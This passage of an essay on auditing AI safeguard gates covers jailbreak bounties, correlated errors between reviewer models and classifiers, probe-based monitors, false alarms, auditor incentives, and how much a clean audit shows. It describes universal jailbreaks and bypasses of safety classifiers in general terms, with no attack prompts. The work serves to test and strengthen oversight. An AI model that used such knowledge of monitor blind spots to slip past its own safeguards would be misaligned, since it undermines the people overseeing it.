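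The result also depends on who takes part. Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that research by one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. It argues that developers need better channels for outsiders to report such findings.

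Rewarding only general bypasses directs attackers towards failures that others could reuse. This rule would be too narrow for a gate that protects customers' passwords, because a repeatable method that leaks one password is already a disaster. The owner of such a gate should reward finding those methods too.

### How separate is separate enough

Hiring a second reviewer helps only if that reviewer finds bypasses the first one misses. Suppose each misses a share *m* of bypasses and their misses have a correlation *ρ*. The share that both miss is

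*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If each misses 20%, together they miss 4% when their errors are independent, but 12% when the correlation is 0.5.

Programmers faced the same question with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals call for launching an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, which then ran all 27 on a million more.

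Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent errors at the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 127. About half of the faults found involved more than one program, and some programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson believed the specification was not to blame. Some parts of the problem may have been hard for everyone.

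Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work. The original paper covered one small application and concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that they are useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, go further, arguing that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of such software.

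*Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that people are trying the method again now that language models have made extra versions cheap. Language models have also made extra reviewers cheap, but different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses.

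Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two percentage points in that set and seven in a larger one. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 models that estimated quantities and found that pairs from the same family did not make distinguishably more similar errors than other pairs.

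These studies suggest that a reviewer from another company is modestly better than one from the builder's own model family, though none of them measured whether two models miss the same bypass. In Ferris and Bonilla's case study, the reviewing agents started without the development conversation but came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the reviewers may have shared that agent's blind spots. For difficult decisions, the operator also asked models from several companies, without showing any model the others' answers.

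Choosing a reviewer that uses a different method may help more than choosing one from a different supplier. Cunningham and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers, which read the text of a conversation, with a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. A gate's owner could pair a model that reads the code with a fuzzer, or with a person who knows how the organisation works in practice.

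The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many bypasses remain unfound. Suppose one reviewer finds ten bypasses and the other finds eight, with four in common. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's bypasses, so its eight may be about 40% of all the bypasses, which would make the total 20. Together they found 14, which would leave six. But if both tend to notice the same easy cases, the overlap is misleadingly large and more than six remain.

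### False alarms and the cost of checking

A reviewer can also report bypasses that don't exist. Shahriar and colleagues found that models often changed a verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the actual flaw. A report should therefore include an input that someone can run against a disposable copy of the gate. If the gate blocks or holds the input, the finding is a false alarm. If the gate allows it, the owner still has to check that the policy forbids that input.

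A developer who fixes a false alarm may tighten a gate that was working and create false blocks. Step 7 catches these, and the easiest way to do this is to run the old and new versions on the same harmless traffic and inspect only the cases where they disagree. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals for their final version in a shadow deployment, in which a gate records its verdicts on real traffic without enforcing them. This avoids disrupting users, but it can't show how an agent would respond to being blocked.

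Checking findings can cost more than generating them. If a model produces 200 reports and an engineer paid $100 an hour spends an hour on each, checking them costs $20,000. In the earlier example, a bypass that stayed open for 30 days did $285,000 of extra harm. An audit that costs $30,000 in total pays for itself if it has more than about an 11% chance of closing such a bypass before anyone uses it.

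### Who pays the reviewer

A reviewer who wants more work from a company has a reason not to embarrass it. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test and published the results in an announcement promoting auto mode. Apollo sells a product for overseeing AI agents and hopes to run more audits for leading AI companies. These incentives don't show that the results are wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to details that others can check, such as the use of held-out attacks.

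Bounties create the opposite incentive, because participants earn money by finding something. They may exaggerate their findings, but the owner can test a reproducible example. The owner also has an incentive to reject valid claims, which is another reason to define a bypass beforehand.

An outside audit can depend less on the owner's goodwill if the contract fixes the fee regardless of the result and lets the reviewer publish the miss rate and the number of attacks. Kaur argues that better methods can't remove the conflict of interest in self-assessment, and that independent evaluators should also judge whether a test's design supports the claim. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies publish how easily people can bypass their safeguards and the false-positive rates on harmless requests.

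### What an audit that finds nothing supports

A clean audit is only as informative as the reviewer is good at finding bypasses. Let *P* be the chance that the gate had one before the audit, and *d* the chance that the reviewer would have found it. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the gate has a bypass falls to

*P*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *Pd*).

If there is a 50% chance that a gate has a bypass, a clean audit by a reviewer who finds 90% of bypasses lowers that chance to 9%. A clean audit by a reviewer who finds 20% of them lowers it only to 44%.

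To estimate *d*, the owner can plant known bypasses in copies of the gate and see whether the reviewer finds them. Kaur calls a system with a known fault a positive control, and notes that laboratories often build them but rarely report how often their testers succeed against them. Planted bypasses may be easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate of *d* too high.

A skilled search can provide far more evidence of safety than a large fixed test. Kaur considers a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If this campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as a clean run on about 4,400 fixed prompts meant to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. A campaign that succeeds equally often against unsafe and acceptable systems provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate.

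Repeating an audit helps if reviewers try new ideas each time. If a gate has a 50% chance of having a bypass and each reviewer finds half of all bypasses, one clean audit lowers that chance to 33%, and a second, independent clean audit lowers it to 20%. If the second reviewer thinks exactly like the first, the chance stays at 33%.

A clean result also applies only to the version the reviewer examined. AISI recommends reassessing safeguards regularly because new attack methods appear after release. Apollo Research plans to repeat its audits when a developer ships a new version of a gate, or when the models behind it become more likely to take dangerous actions.
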